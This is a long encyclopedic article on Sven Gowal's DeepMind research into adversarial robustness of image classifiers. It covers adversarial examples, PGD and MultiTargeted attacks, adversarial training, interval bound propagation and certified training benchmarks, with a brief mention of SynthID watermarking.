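# Sven Gowal's work on verifiable robustness and AI watermarking

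## Who Sven Gowal is and what problem the work addresses

Sven Gowal is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Gowal's research there has addressed two problems. The first is that image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures, can give wrong answers when someone alters a picture by amounts too small to see. The second is how to establish afterwards that a picture came from an AI system. SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google adds to images its models generate, serves this purpose. The problems are related because a person trying to remove a watermark is also searching for a small change that makes a neural network give a wrong answer about an image.

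### Career

Gowal received a master's degree from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in October 2007 and joined a robotics laboratory there the following May. According to EPFL, Gowal began doctoral work under Alcherio Martinoli in October 2008 on graph-theoretic methods for controlling large groups of robots. These methods treat the robots as points in a network, and each robot steers by what it can sense of its neighbours. Gowal defended the thesis, *A Framework for Graph-Based Distributed Rendezvous of Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems*, on 16 August 2013. It is about bringing together robots that, like cars, cannot move sideways. Other papers from those years cover safe convoys on highways and a warning system for rear-end collisions, and a 2012 paper with Martinoli is about computing routes that guarantee the robots meet.

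By 2018 Gowal was at DeepMind. ML Anthology's page *Gowal, Sven* lists 33 machine-learning papers, the earliest of which, from 2018, is about proving properties of neural networks. Two papers from 2019 are about recommender systems. Most of those from 2020 to 2023 are about robustness, meaning how well a model holds up when its inputs change. The one from 2025 is about watermarks.

Gowal's move to watermarking had become public by August 2023, when Gowal and Kohli (2023) announced SynthID in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* and named themselves as the project's leaders. Pushmeet Kohli had been Gowal's co-author since the 2018 verification work. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, October 2025) still lists Gowal as lead, with Google DeepMind as the affiliation.

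### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind blog post that Gowal co-wrote, uses a picture of a three-toed sloth as an example. A classifier labels the picture correctly with more than 99% confidence. Adding a carefully calculated pattern of noise makes the classifier label it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. No pixel changes by more than 0.0078, and a person still sees the same sloth. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change is two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

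A much simpler classifier, whose score is just a weighted sum of pixel values, shows how changes this small can matter. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values. Suppose each has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker moves each value by 0.0078 in whichever direction raises the score. Each change adds only 0.000078, but together they raise the score by about 11.7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically move the score by about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the input changes very little.

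Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on what the attacker may do, so researchers specify a threat model in advance, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. In the threat model behind most of Gowal's early work, the attacker wants any wrong label and may change every pixel value by at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation radius. If x is the original image and δ (delta) is the change, the attacker must keep ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest entry in δ, ignoring sign. In the sloth example, ε is 2/255.

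This limit is popular largely because it is easy to state and compute with, but it excludes many changes that would not confuse a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or putting a sticker in one corner changes many pixel values by far more than 2/255. A good result under the ℓ∞ limit is therefore evidence that a model resists faint noise, but it is little evidence that the model resists changes like these. In lecture slides from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, Aleksander Madry lists rotations and shifts among the other changes one might allow and calls the choice important, but does not pursue it.

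### Training against an attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ (theta), to make its average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Madry and four colleagues proposed in 2017 to train on the worst allowed version of each image instead. Their method, adversarial training, has this goal:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

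Here x is a training image and y is its correct label. In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the network fixed and looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss the most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses parameters θ that keep even this worst-case loss small. Both can use the gradient because the network is differentiable. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each number. The trainer uses the gradient with respect to θ to lower the loss, while the attacker uses the gradient with respect to δ to raise it.

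Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual way to attempt the inner maximum. It starts from a random change within the limit and then repeats one step:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε )

The gradient of the loss with respect to δ is g, and α is a small step size. Taking the sign moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping moves any value past the limit back to it, which is the "projection" in the name. A further clip keeps the result a valid image. After some number of steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed, and may start again from another random point because different starts can lead to different results. The attacker must know the network's parameters to compute the gradient directly.

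In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a network without any defense on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.65% of the unaltered test digits. Under PGD, its error rose to 27.72% at ε = 0.1 and 99.57% at ε = 0.2. A network they trained adversarially, by Madry's method, had an error of 1.34% under the same attack at ε = 0.1 and did no worse than the undefended network on unaltered digits. Adversarial training takes longer because every step includes an attack. With seven PGD steps per update, one pass through the training data took 8.5 seconds on a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training.

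### What a failed attack and a failed proof leave open

That 1.34% is the share of digits on which one particular attack succeeded. PGD climbs from its starting point to a nearby high point of the loss, which may not be the highest point the attacker could reach. Gowal and Dvijotham's 2018 paper opens with an example of this. They took a small network that seemed robust and an image of an eight, and ran PGD with ε = 0.1 for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst image they found this way as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that the network classified as a two.

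Earlier defences had failed on a much larger scale. Some made the gradient useless to attackers, but a better search could still find images that fooled the network. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust under weak attacks had "essentially 0% adversarial accuracy" under stronger ones.

For a given image, define the network's margin as the highest score it gives to any wrong label minus the score it gives to the right one, so that a positive margin means a wrong answer. Let M be the largest margin that any allowed change to the image can produce. Computing M exactly would show whether any such change can cause a wrong answer, but for a large network this usually takes too much computation. An attacker who tries out changes finds a lower bound L, which may be too low because the attacker may miss the most damaging change. A verification method proves an upper bound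 U, so L ≤ M ≤ U, but U may be too high because the method allows for some combinations of values that the network could never produce.

If L is above zero, the attack has found an image that fools the network. If U is below zero, no allowed change can fool it, so future attacks under the same threat model will fail too. If, for example, L is −0.4 and U is 1.2, both the attack and the proof have failed. A stronger attack might succeed, or the network may be safe on this image and the bound too loose to prove it.

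Over a whole test set, the error under attack is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and the verified error is an upper bound. For one MNIST network, trained with an earlier method by Wong and colleagues that is designed to make proofs possible, Gowal and colleagues measured an error of 2.89% under PGD and a verified error of 3.01% at ε = 0.1. To get the upper bound, they ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, used a looser calculation when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. The true worst-case error is therefore between 289 and 301 of the 10,000 test digits, so PGD missed at most 12. PGD can wrongly suggest that an image is safe, as it did with the eight, but such failures can be rare.

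However, this is known only where a proof is available. For the adversarially trained network with its 1.34% error, the researchers could not establish a useful ceiling within their time limits. Its measured error is less than half that of Wong's network, so it may well be safer. But it was trained against PGD and may have weaknesses that PGD does not find. Anyone choosing between the two networks has to weigh a lower measured error against a proven limit on the error. Much of Gowal's work in 2018 and 2019 aimed to avoid that choice by using a technique called interval bound propagation to train networks whose ceilings are easy to compute.

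### Bugs, specifications and safety

The sloth post, which DeepMind published on 28 March 2019, gives the fullest account of why its Robust and Verified Deep Learning group thought this work was worth doing. Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Gowal wrote it. They start from ordinary software, where a bug is any behaviour that departs from the specification, the statement of what a system is supposed to do. Over decades, engineers have developed tools against bugs that range from testing single components to formal proof. Machine-learning developers mostly train a model on one set of data and test it on another. That measures average performance, and a model can do very well on average while failing badly on particular inputs. The older tools are hard to apply to neural networks, which may have hundreds of millions of parameters and little structure for an engineer to reason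 about.

Kohli and colleagues divide the remedy into testing, training and formal verification. Testing, in their sense, is a deliberate search for the worst case. Their examples include not only image models but also reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. One method searches directly for situations in which the agent's expected reward is lowest. Another trains a second model to predict, from past experience, which situations are likely to end in failure, and concentrates the tests there. These methods found in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to uncover or would have missed. Agents that navigated 3D mazes as well as humans on average failed completely on some surprisingly simple mazes. Even after the researchers removed many of the walls from a maze that an agent had failed, the agent still got lost.

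Such a search can only show that bugs exist, and when it finds none, it tends to make a model look better than it is. During training, Gowal and his co-authors compute a bound on the worst violation of a specification and train the network to reduce that bound. Formal verification is then used to assess the largest possible violation in the finished network. Their approach uses duality, a technique from the mathematics of optimisation, to compute an upper bound on this violation with a manageable amount of computation, though the bound may be well above the true value. They describe the approach as "sound but incomplete", meaning that it never certifies a false property but sometimes cannot certify a true one.

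They treat this as a safety matter because in some uses a single mistake has large consequences, so even a very small probability of failure is unacceptable. Testing against a weak adversary gives developers a false sense of security. They also insist that systems must withstand natural failures as well as hostile ones, and the maze failures arose without an attacker. Safety in this sense is close to reliability engineering. They make no argument in the post about AI systems with aims of their own, although they do expect specifications to become harder to write as systems grow more capable.

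The argument explains well why average performance is not enough, but it is weaker as a general route to safe systems because someone has to write the specification down. "If no pixel changes by more than ε, the label stays the same" is easy to write, but hardly anyone deploying a system cares about exactly that. Kohli and colleagues themselves call small image perturbations a testbed, ask for specifications closer to real-world concerns, and say that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely. They propose systems that start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback, which in 2019 was a research direction without results to report.

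### Statements by Gowal alone

It is hard to say how far these are Gowal's personal views, because Gowal has published very little alone since the thesis. *A Perspective on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Gowal's invited talk at a workshop of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, is listed in the workshop's programme without a summary. Gowal gave a talk with the same title on 28 January 2022 at *TrustML Young Scientist Seminar #1* (2022), part of an online series from RIKEN-AIP, a Japanese research institute.

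According to the three-sentence abstract of Gowal's seminar talk *A Perspective on Adversarial Robustness*, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, had risen from 44% to 66% since Madry's work. The talk was to include an "educated guess" about where the field was heading, but the abstract contains neither the guess nor anything about safety or policy. Gowal's Google Research profile page lists publications but no statement of views. Positions on what robustness is for, or on how companies should label AI-generated images, come from texts he wrote with others and belong to all the co-authors jointly.

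## Proofs that a classifier cannot be fooled

Proving that no allowed change to an input can fool a classifier requires an upper bound below zero on the network's margin, which is the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the right one. Gowal and other DeepMind researchers published two ways to compute such a bound in 2018. Dual verification is applied to a trained network and takes up to five minutes to lower the bound for each pair of an image and a wrong label. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a much cruder bound but takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so a developer can use it at every step of training.

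### Dual verification

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, treat verification as a search for the largest violation of a specification. Gowal was the third of five authors. They write the violation as

cᵀx + d

where x is the network's output and c and d encode the specification. To ask whether label j can overtake the correct label i, they give c the value +1 at j, −1 at i and 0 elsewhere. If the largest value that any allowed input can produce is below zero, the specification holds. Finding that value exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The difficulty comes from the requirement that every layer's values follow from those of the layer before.

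Dvijotham and colleagues relax this requirement. For each neuron, they add a term to the violation equal to a multiplier λ times the difference between the neuron's value and the value computed from the previous layer. In a real run of the network these two values are equal, so the added terms are zero and the violation is unchanged. The maximum of the relaxed problem is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum, whatever the multipliers are. It is also easy to compute, because the layers no longer depend on each other and an algorithm can maximise over one neuron at a time. A second algorithm then searches for the multipliers that give the lowest bound. It can stop at any time, since any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound.

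Most exact solvers at the time required piecewise-linear networks, while this method also handles smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. On small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with these smooth functions, the verified error bounds were close to the error rate found by an attack when no pixel changed by more than about two brightness levels. Dvijotham and colleagues also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, though they called that model's quality "rather poor".

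The relaxation needs a range for every neuron before it can start. The simplest way to get these ranges is interval arithmetic, but Dvijotham and colleagues warn that the results could be quite loose. IBP uses the same calculation and trains the network until the ranges are tighter.

### How interval bound propagation works

IBP computes a lower and an upper limit on every value in the network, layer by layer. At the input, each pixel value x may lie anywhere from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. For such a layer it is convenient to describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width:

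μ' = Wμ + b

r' = |W|r

Here |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The layer transforms the centre as it would any input. The radii add up and never cancel, because in the worst case every input sits at whichever end of its range moves the output furthest.

After a linear layer, most networks apply a ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A larger input never gives a smaller output, so applying the ReLU to the lower limit μ' − r' and the upper limit μ' + r' gives the limits of the output. At the last layer, every class has a range for its logit, the raw score that decides the answer. The worst-case logits are the lowest value for the true class and the highest value for every other class. If the true class still has the highest logit, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer.

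Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The hidden layer computes h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2. The true class has the logit h1 + h2, and the only other class has the logit h1 + 0.3.

- h1 has centre 0.3 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- h2 has centre 0.7 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Both ranges are positive, so a ReLU changes nothing.
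- The true logit is at least 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.
- The rival logit is at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

With these limits, the rival could lead by up to 0.2, so the proof fails. But this calculation uses h1 = 0.1 for the true class and h1 = 0.5 for the rival, and no single input gives both. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last layer with the specification. The rival's lead is then (h1 + 0.3) − (h1 + h2) = 0.3 − h2, so h1 cancels. Since h2 is at least 0.5, the lead is at most −0.2, and the proof succeeds. In this example the bound is exact, because the lead reaches −0.2 when both inputs are at their lowest.

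Merging removes the double counting only in the last layer, but in one comparison on MNIST at ε = 0.4, it still lowered the verified error of a small network by 3.88 percentage points.

For training, Gowal and colleagues combine two losses:

loss = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

The ordinary logits are z, the worst-case logits are ẑ, and y is the correct label. The function ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and κ (kappa) sets the balance between the ordinary and worst-case losses. In the example, the true class leads by 0.4 on the unaltered input, for a cross-entropy of 0.51, and by 0.2 in the worst case, for a cross-entropy of 0.60. With κ = ½, the combined loss is about 0.56, which training can lower by changing the network's weights.

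Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. Then κ falls to ½ or 0 while ε slowly rises. ε has to rise slowly because the radii can grow very quickly from layer to layer in a large untrained network. Without the slow rise, no network in the researchers' MNIST test at ε = 0.4 got more than 11.35% of the digits right, which is the score for answering "one" every time. On CIFAR-10, the researchers spent 5,000 steps on ordinary training, raised ε over the next 50,000 and then trained for another 45,000. They also trained with an ε 10% larger than the one they wanted to verify.

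### Results in 2018

Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with ordinary training, adversarial training and the method of Wong and colleagues on networks of three sizes. They could not scale Wong's method to the largest, which had 230,000 hidden units. They measured verified error using the exact solver with a time limit, rather than IBP's own bounds, so that no method would benefit from being scored by its own measure.

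On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verified error fell from 19.32%, the best earlier result they list, to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%. The CIFAR-10 comparison is a little generous, because several of the same researchers had already reached 73.33% with another method, though at the slightly easier limit of 0.03, or 7.65/255. Computing power also mattered, since the 67.96% came from 3,200 passes through the training data on 32 of Google's specialised chips, while a shorter run of 350 passes with smaller batches reached 71.70%.

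They also trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 its verified error was 93.87%, better than the 99.9% from always guessing the same class, but it was wrong on 84.04% of unaltered images. An adversarially trained network, which comes with no proof, was wrong on only 51.52% of unaltered images and 70.03% under PGD, so few people would choose the verified network for actual use.

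The speed of IBP made these larger experiments possible. One pass through the MNIST training data with the small network took 3.5 seconds using IBP and two minutes using Wong's method. Adversarial training took more than twice as long as IBP.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the published verified error of Wong's method was 46.11%, lower than IBP's 49.98%. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks with Wong's method themselves, they got 49.96%, almost the same as IBP, which made fewer mistakes on unaltered images. In their experience, Wong's method works better when the radius is small.

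They also used the solver to measure how loose IBP's bounds were after training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone proved an error of at most 68.44%, and the solver lowered this only to 67.96%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it lowered the bound from 8.21% to 8.05%. The gap was much larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver lowered the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%, so IBP's fast bound is not always tight enough, even for networks trained with IBP.

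### Why a loose bound can train well, and what it costs

The bound is loose for an arbitrary network, but training tightens it. Two weights of opposite sign may cancel in the output, yet both widen the range in r' = |W|r. Training therefore lowers the loss by shrinking weights, sometimes nearly to zero, which leaves less cancellation, so IBP overestimates the range by less. Gowal and colleagues plotted this for a tiny network with two inputs. IBP's box around the possible outputs was far too large at first but fitted closely by the end of training.

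Training with a tighter bound than IBP's usually gives worse results. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite an explanation from Jovanović and colleagues that tighter bounds make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. IBP's loss is cruder but changes more smoothly as the weights change.

However, a network with fewer useful weights can represent less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network misclassified 50.51% of unaltered images, compared with 20.33% for the adversarially trained network and 16.66% for the ordinary one. Gowal and colleagues concluded from the sparse filters in the first layer that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity.

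Some of this may be unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. A better choice of weights therefore cannot always make the intervals tight enough, though the proof does not measure how much accuracy is lost on photographs.

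### Certified training since 2018

Later researchers built on IBP, usually calling verified accuracy "certified" accuracy. CROWN-IBP (2020), which Gowal co-wrote with Huan Zhang and others, uses intervals for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the output, then gradually switches to intervals alone during training. Shi and colleagues (2021) used better starting weights and an extra penalty term to shorten the phase of training in which ε slowly increases.

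More recent methods mix IBP with attacks. SABR (2023) runs PGD to find a damaging input and then propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss. Neither training loss is an upper bound, because both leave out part of the allowed changes. The certificates are still valid because a separate solver checks the finished network over the whole range of allowed changes.

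Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tested how much these additions had helped. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark and kept those that no other combination beat on both clean and verified accuracy. At 2/255, the hybrids were clearly better than plain IBP. At 8/255, all four methods performed about equally, and the researchers found only marginal progress since IBP was introduced.

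Their work also shows that an independent group can exceed the 2018 CIFAR-10 result with IBP. Their tuned version reached a verified accuracy of 35.35%, compared with 32.04% in 2018 (a verified error of 67.96%). This was not a rerun of the original experiment, because they used a newer seven-layer network, the improvements by Shi and colleagues and a stronger solver.

Melis and colleagues report a slightly higher figure with AD-CERT. They train a "teacher" network adversarially. A "student" network then learns to give the teacher's answers on attacked images, while an IBP term keeps the student's robustness provable. The table gives clean accuracy and then verified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

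| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 70.16 / 50.02 | 49.49 / 32.04 | Gowal and colleagues |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | Melis and colleagues |
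| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | Melis and colleagues |

Differences of half a point mean little here, because repeated runs with the same settings vary by about that much. Kaulen and colleagues also chose their settings using the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose settings using separate images, the results were almost always worse, so published figures of this kind are probably too high.

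SortNet, the best at 8/255, is designed so that its output never moves further than its input, and the proof needs only the size of the top score's lead over the next. It is not an IBP method. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. On the downscaled ImageNet at 1/255, De Palma's own teacher-and-student method reached 14.12% verified and 28.62% clean accuracy, compared with 6.13% and 15.96% for the 2018 network.

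Making a classifier verifiable still greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Melis and colleagues' teacher at 8/255 classified 73.55% of these images correctly, almost 20 points more than the student. It also did better under a strong set of attacks, with 41.99% accuracy against the student's 36.69%. But when they tried to verify the teacher, the solver could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

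Interval bounds are also used for more than image noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies them to a model's parameters during training, to limit the damage that tampered training data could do. *BernBRS* (2026) uses IBP's worst-case logits to train networks with a different kind of activation function, and raises ε only while verified accuracy stays high. In *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), the gap between test and verified accuracy was 0.99 points for a four-qubit model and 39.71 points for a ten-qubit model. PGD lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 0.14 points, so much of that gap probably comes from loose bounds, an old weakness of IBP, and not from real failures.

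### Whether anyone can write the specification

All the percentages above concern one specification, that the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than ε. In *Robust ML*, lecture slides from 2023 or later, Aleksander Mądry lists the 2018 IBP paper as part of the field's progress, then questions whether certification is the right approach. He identifies the main obstacle as the "lack of proper specification". He asks whether anyone can really find an explicit specification for a scene in which the weather, the time of day and the colours of a hull and a flag can all change. He sees the same difficulty with tampered training data and with data that changes after training.

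Mądry also objects that explicit specifications go against what people need machine learning for. This is a strong point, because if someone could write down exactly which pictures show a plane, there would be little reason to train a classifier. Mądry instead proposes monitoring and auditing models with tools that trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it or find consistent failures, such as recognising cats indoors but not outdoors.

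But a specification does not have to define the whole task. Dvijotham and colleagues had already tried some partial ones in 2018. They trained a classifier on the histories of 10,000 software projects to predict whether a project would pass 40 commits, or saved changes, within 250 days. They bounded how often its prediction could flip if someone altered the input features by up to 3% at each time step. They could state this requirement without a theory of what makes a project active. In another test, they bounded how large an error small changes to two handwritten digits could cause in the sum of the predicted digits, and the bound was close to the largest error an attack had found.

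Gowal co-wrote three later papers that went further. The 2018 dual method needs specifications that are linear in the network's outputs. One of the later papers, *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), extended verification to some non-linear ones. One such specification requires a learned model of a physical system to respect the conservation of energy. Another requires that if an attack changes a label, the new label is close in meaning to the original, and a person has to decide which labels are close.

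Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied IBP to text in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They allowed an attacker to swap words for synonyms or change single characters. If ten words in a sentence have five substitutes each, the sentence has about 60 million versions, too many to test one by one for every sentence. IBP covers them all in one calculation. The networks lost little accuracy on unaltered text. The guarantee covers only the allowed substitutions, so it does not extend to a paraphrase that reorders the sentence.

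Some requirements are about probabilities, for example that a network should not be confident about a picture unlike anything in its training data. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues dealt with these in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021). They replaced the multipliers of dual verification with functions of a layer's values, which they call functional Lagrangians. The best choice of functions gives an exact answer in theory, but they had to use simple functions in practice, which give valid but looser bounds. They tested the method on image classifiers with random elements.

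These extensions address part of Mądry's objection. If a developer can state a requirement, such as energy conservation or a list of synonyms, a proof can rule out violations before anyone uses the system, which monitoring cannot do. But there is still nothing precise to prove for a request like "recognise planes", Mądry's closing example.

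## Experiments on training against attacks

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, classifies 73.71% of test images correctly under attack. The best verified accuracy is about 40%. The 73.71% figure is unproven and depends on the attack used, so Gowal and other DeepMind researchers worked on attacks as well as training.

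### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

PGD usually works by increasing a single loss, such as the highest wrong logit minus the right one, which can lead it towards a class that can never win. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give an example with one input number and three classes. Lowering the input within the limit eventually makes one wrong class win, while raising it brings the other wrong class closer to the right one but never past it. If PGD starts above the original value, it keeps raising the input until it reaches the edge of the allowed range, where the answer is still right. Half of all random starts end this way, so the probability that at least one of two starts succeeds is 1 − 0.5², or 75%.

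Their attack, MultiTargeted, gives each wrong class t its own loss:

loss for class t = z_t − z_y

Here z_t is the logit of the wrong class and z_y is the logit of the right class. Each restart targets one wrong class, so covering all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 takes at least nine restarts. In the example, two restarts always succeed. If the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed range, MultiTargeted provably finds the worst change with one restart per wrong class.

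Gowal and colleagues also sampled a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When a successful attack existed, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, but this rate fell to 92.39% when an attack could produce only one of the wrong classes. Good classifiers leave few wrong classes within an attack's reach, so PGD is most likely to overestimate the robustness of the best networks.

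Adversarially trained networks are often nearly linear close to their training images, so MultiTargeted works well on many of them too. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for carefully tuned PGD with the same computation. Of two ImageNet networks, the one with extra noise-removing layers appeared more robust under PGD, but the two appeared about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Plain PGD did slightly better on Madry's MNIST network, which is far from linear, so the number of starting points matters more than the choice of loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found no loss that was reliable on its own.

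The choice of attack matters much more when training has made the gradient misleading. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained one large network with MART, a method that treats images the network gets wrong differently from those it gets right. The network scored 71.08% against 20 steps of PGD but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks that included MultiTargeted. If they had used only the weaker test, they could have reported a score that no one reached under strong attacks until 2024.

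### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences run an optimisation on every new image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network before it classifies the image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of them and found that the reported accuracy of all nine was too high. The accuracy of one that cleans images with a generative model fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. Another's fell from 51.02% to 3.7%, and that defence took 518 times as long to classify an image as the network it was meant to protect. Four of the defences made an already robust network slightly worse.

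A software default explains some of the inflated scores. The researchers who proposed these defences had run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the underlying network and then passed the resulting images to the full defence. When AutoAttack fails, it returns the original image. It fails often against a robust network, so the defence was mostly classifying unaltered images. Croce and colleagues instead gave the defence the altered images from the failed attacks. One defence's score then fell from 60.9% to 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the underlying network scored on its own.

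They advise researchers to attack the whole defence with a method designed for it, and to check that the defence beats the plain network under attacks that see only the predicted label. They still consider the approach promising, but their results give little support for that, since even the defences that helped added a lot of computation for a small gain.

### A cheaper way to train

Taking fewer PGD steps makes adversarial training cheaper, but the network may then learn to defeat the weak attack by making its loss surface very uneven, which leaves it open to stronger attacks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, a paper Gowal co-wrote, measured this unevenness as

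γ = the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·g |

where g is the gradient of the loss at the original image x. The formula compares the actual loss after a change δ with the loss that a straight-line forecast from x would give. When they trained with one or two PGD steps, γ was around 10. With four or more, it was around 0.1.

Their method adds two penalties to the training loss, γ and the size of the change predicted from the gradient, |δ·g|. Keeping both small limits any attack, because an attack can raise the loss by no more than their sum. This does not prove robustness, because the researchers search for the largest γ with gradient steps and may miss it.

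The search needs fewer steps than adversarial training does, and on ImageNet the whole process was five times faster. The network reached 47% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 in a test on only 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 it scored 56.44% under a weak attack and 52.81% under the strongest. A comparable adversarially trained network fell further, from 57.94% to 49.79%. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network at 52.84% under AutoAttack, so the result held up against attacks that others designed later. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to keep low-compute adversarial training from collapsing.

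### The 2020 study of what makes training work

By 2020, researchers had proposed many changes to Madry's method, but accuracy under attack had improved little in two years. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks, mostly varying one factor at a time, to find which changes helped. They tested the networks with a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

Their baseline reached 50.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adding 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images raised this to 58.41%, by far the largest single gain. These photographs had no CIFAR-10 labels, so an ordinary classifier labeled them. When they made their own selection from the collection, 500,000 images worked better than 200,000, but a million did slightly worse, probably because the additional images were less relevant to the ten classes.

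The other gains were smaller. The table gives them in percentage points of robust accuracy.

| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| Swish/SiLU activation | +0.80 | +1.13 |

TRADES, a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains on the unaltered image and adds a penalty for how much an attack can change the network's prediction. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses it for testing. Swish, also called SiLU, is a smooth alternative to the ReLU. Other smooth functions did not reliably help. Results from ten repeats of the baseline varied by only about a quarter of a point, so gains of around one point are probably real.

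Larger networks did better too, and depth helped more than width. A network with 46 layers beat a wider one with 28 layers by 0.96 points, although both took about five hours to train.

Gowal and colleagues then combined the best choices in a network with 70 layers and 267 million parameters. Under AutoAttack, it reached 65.88% accuracy with the extra photographs and 57.20% without, compared with earlier bests of 59.53% and 53.74%. With the extra photographs, about half of the 6.35-point improvement came from the larger network, since the gain at equal size was 3.27 points. Without them, the larger network accounted for very little of the improvement. The researchers described their result as an accumulation of small factors and thought further progress might need fundamentally new techniques.

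### Augmentation and generated images

Extra photographs also prevent robust overfitting. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall partway through, while it keeps rising on the training images. The usual remedy was to stop training early. Several groups, including Gowal's in 2020, had found that augmentation, which means training on modified copies of the images, did not help.

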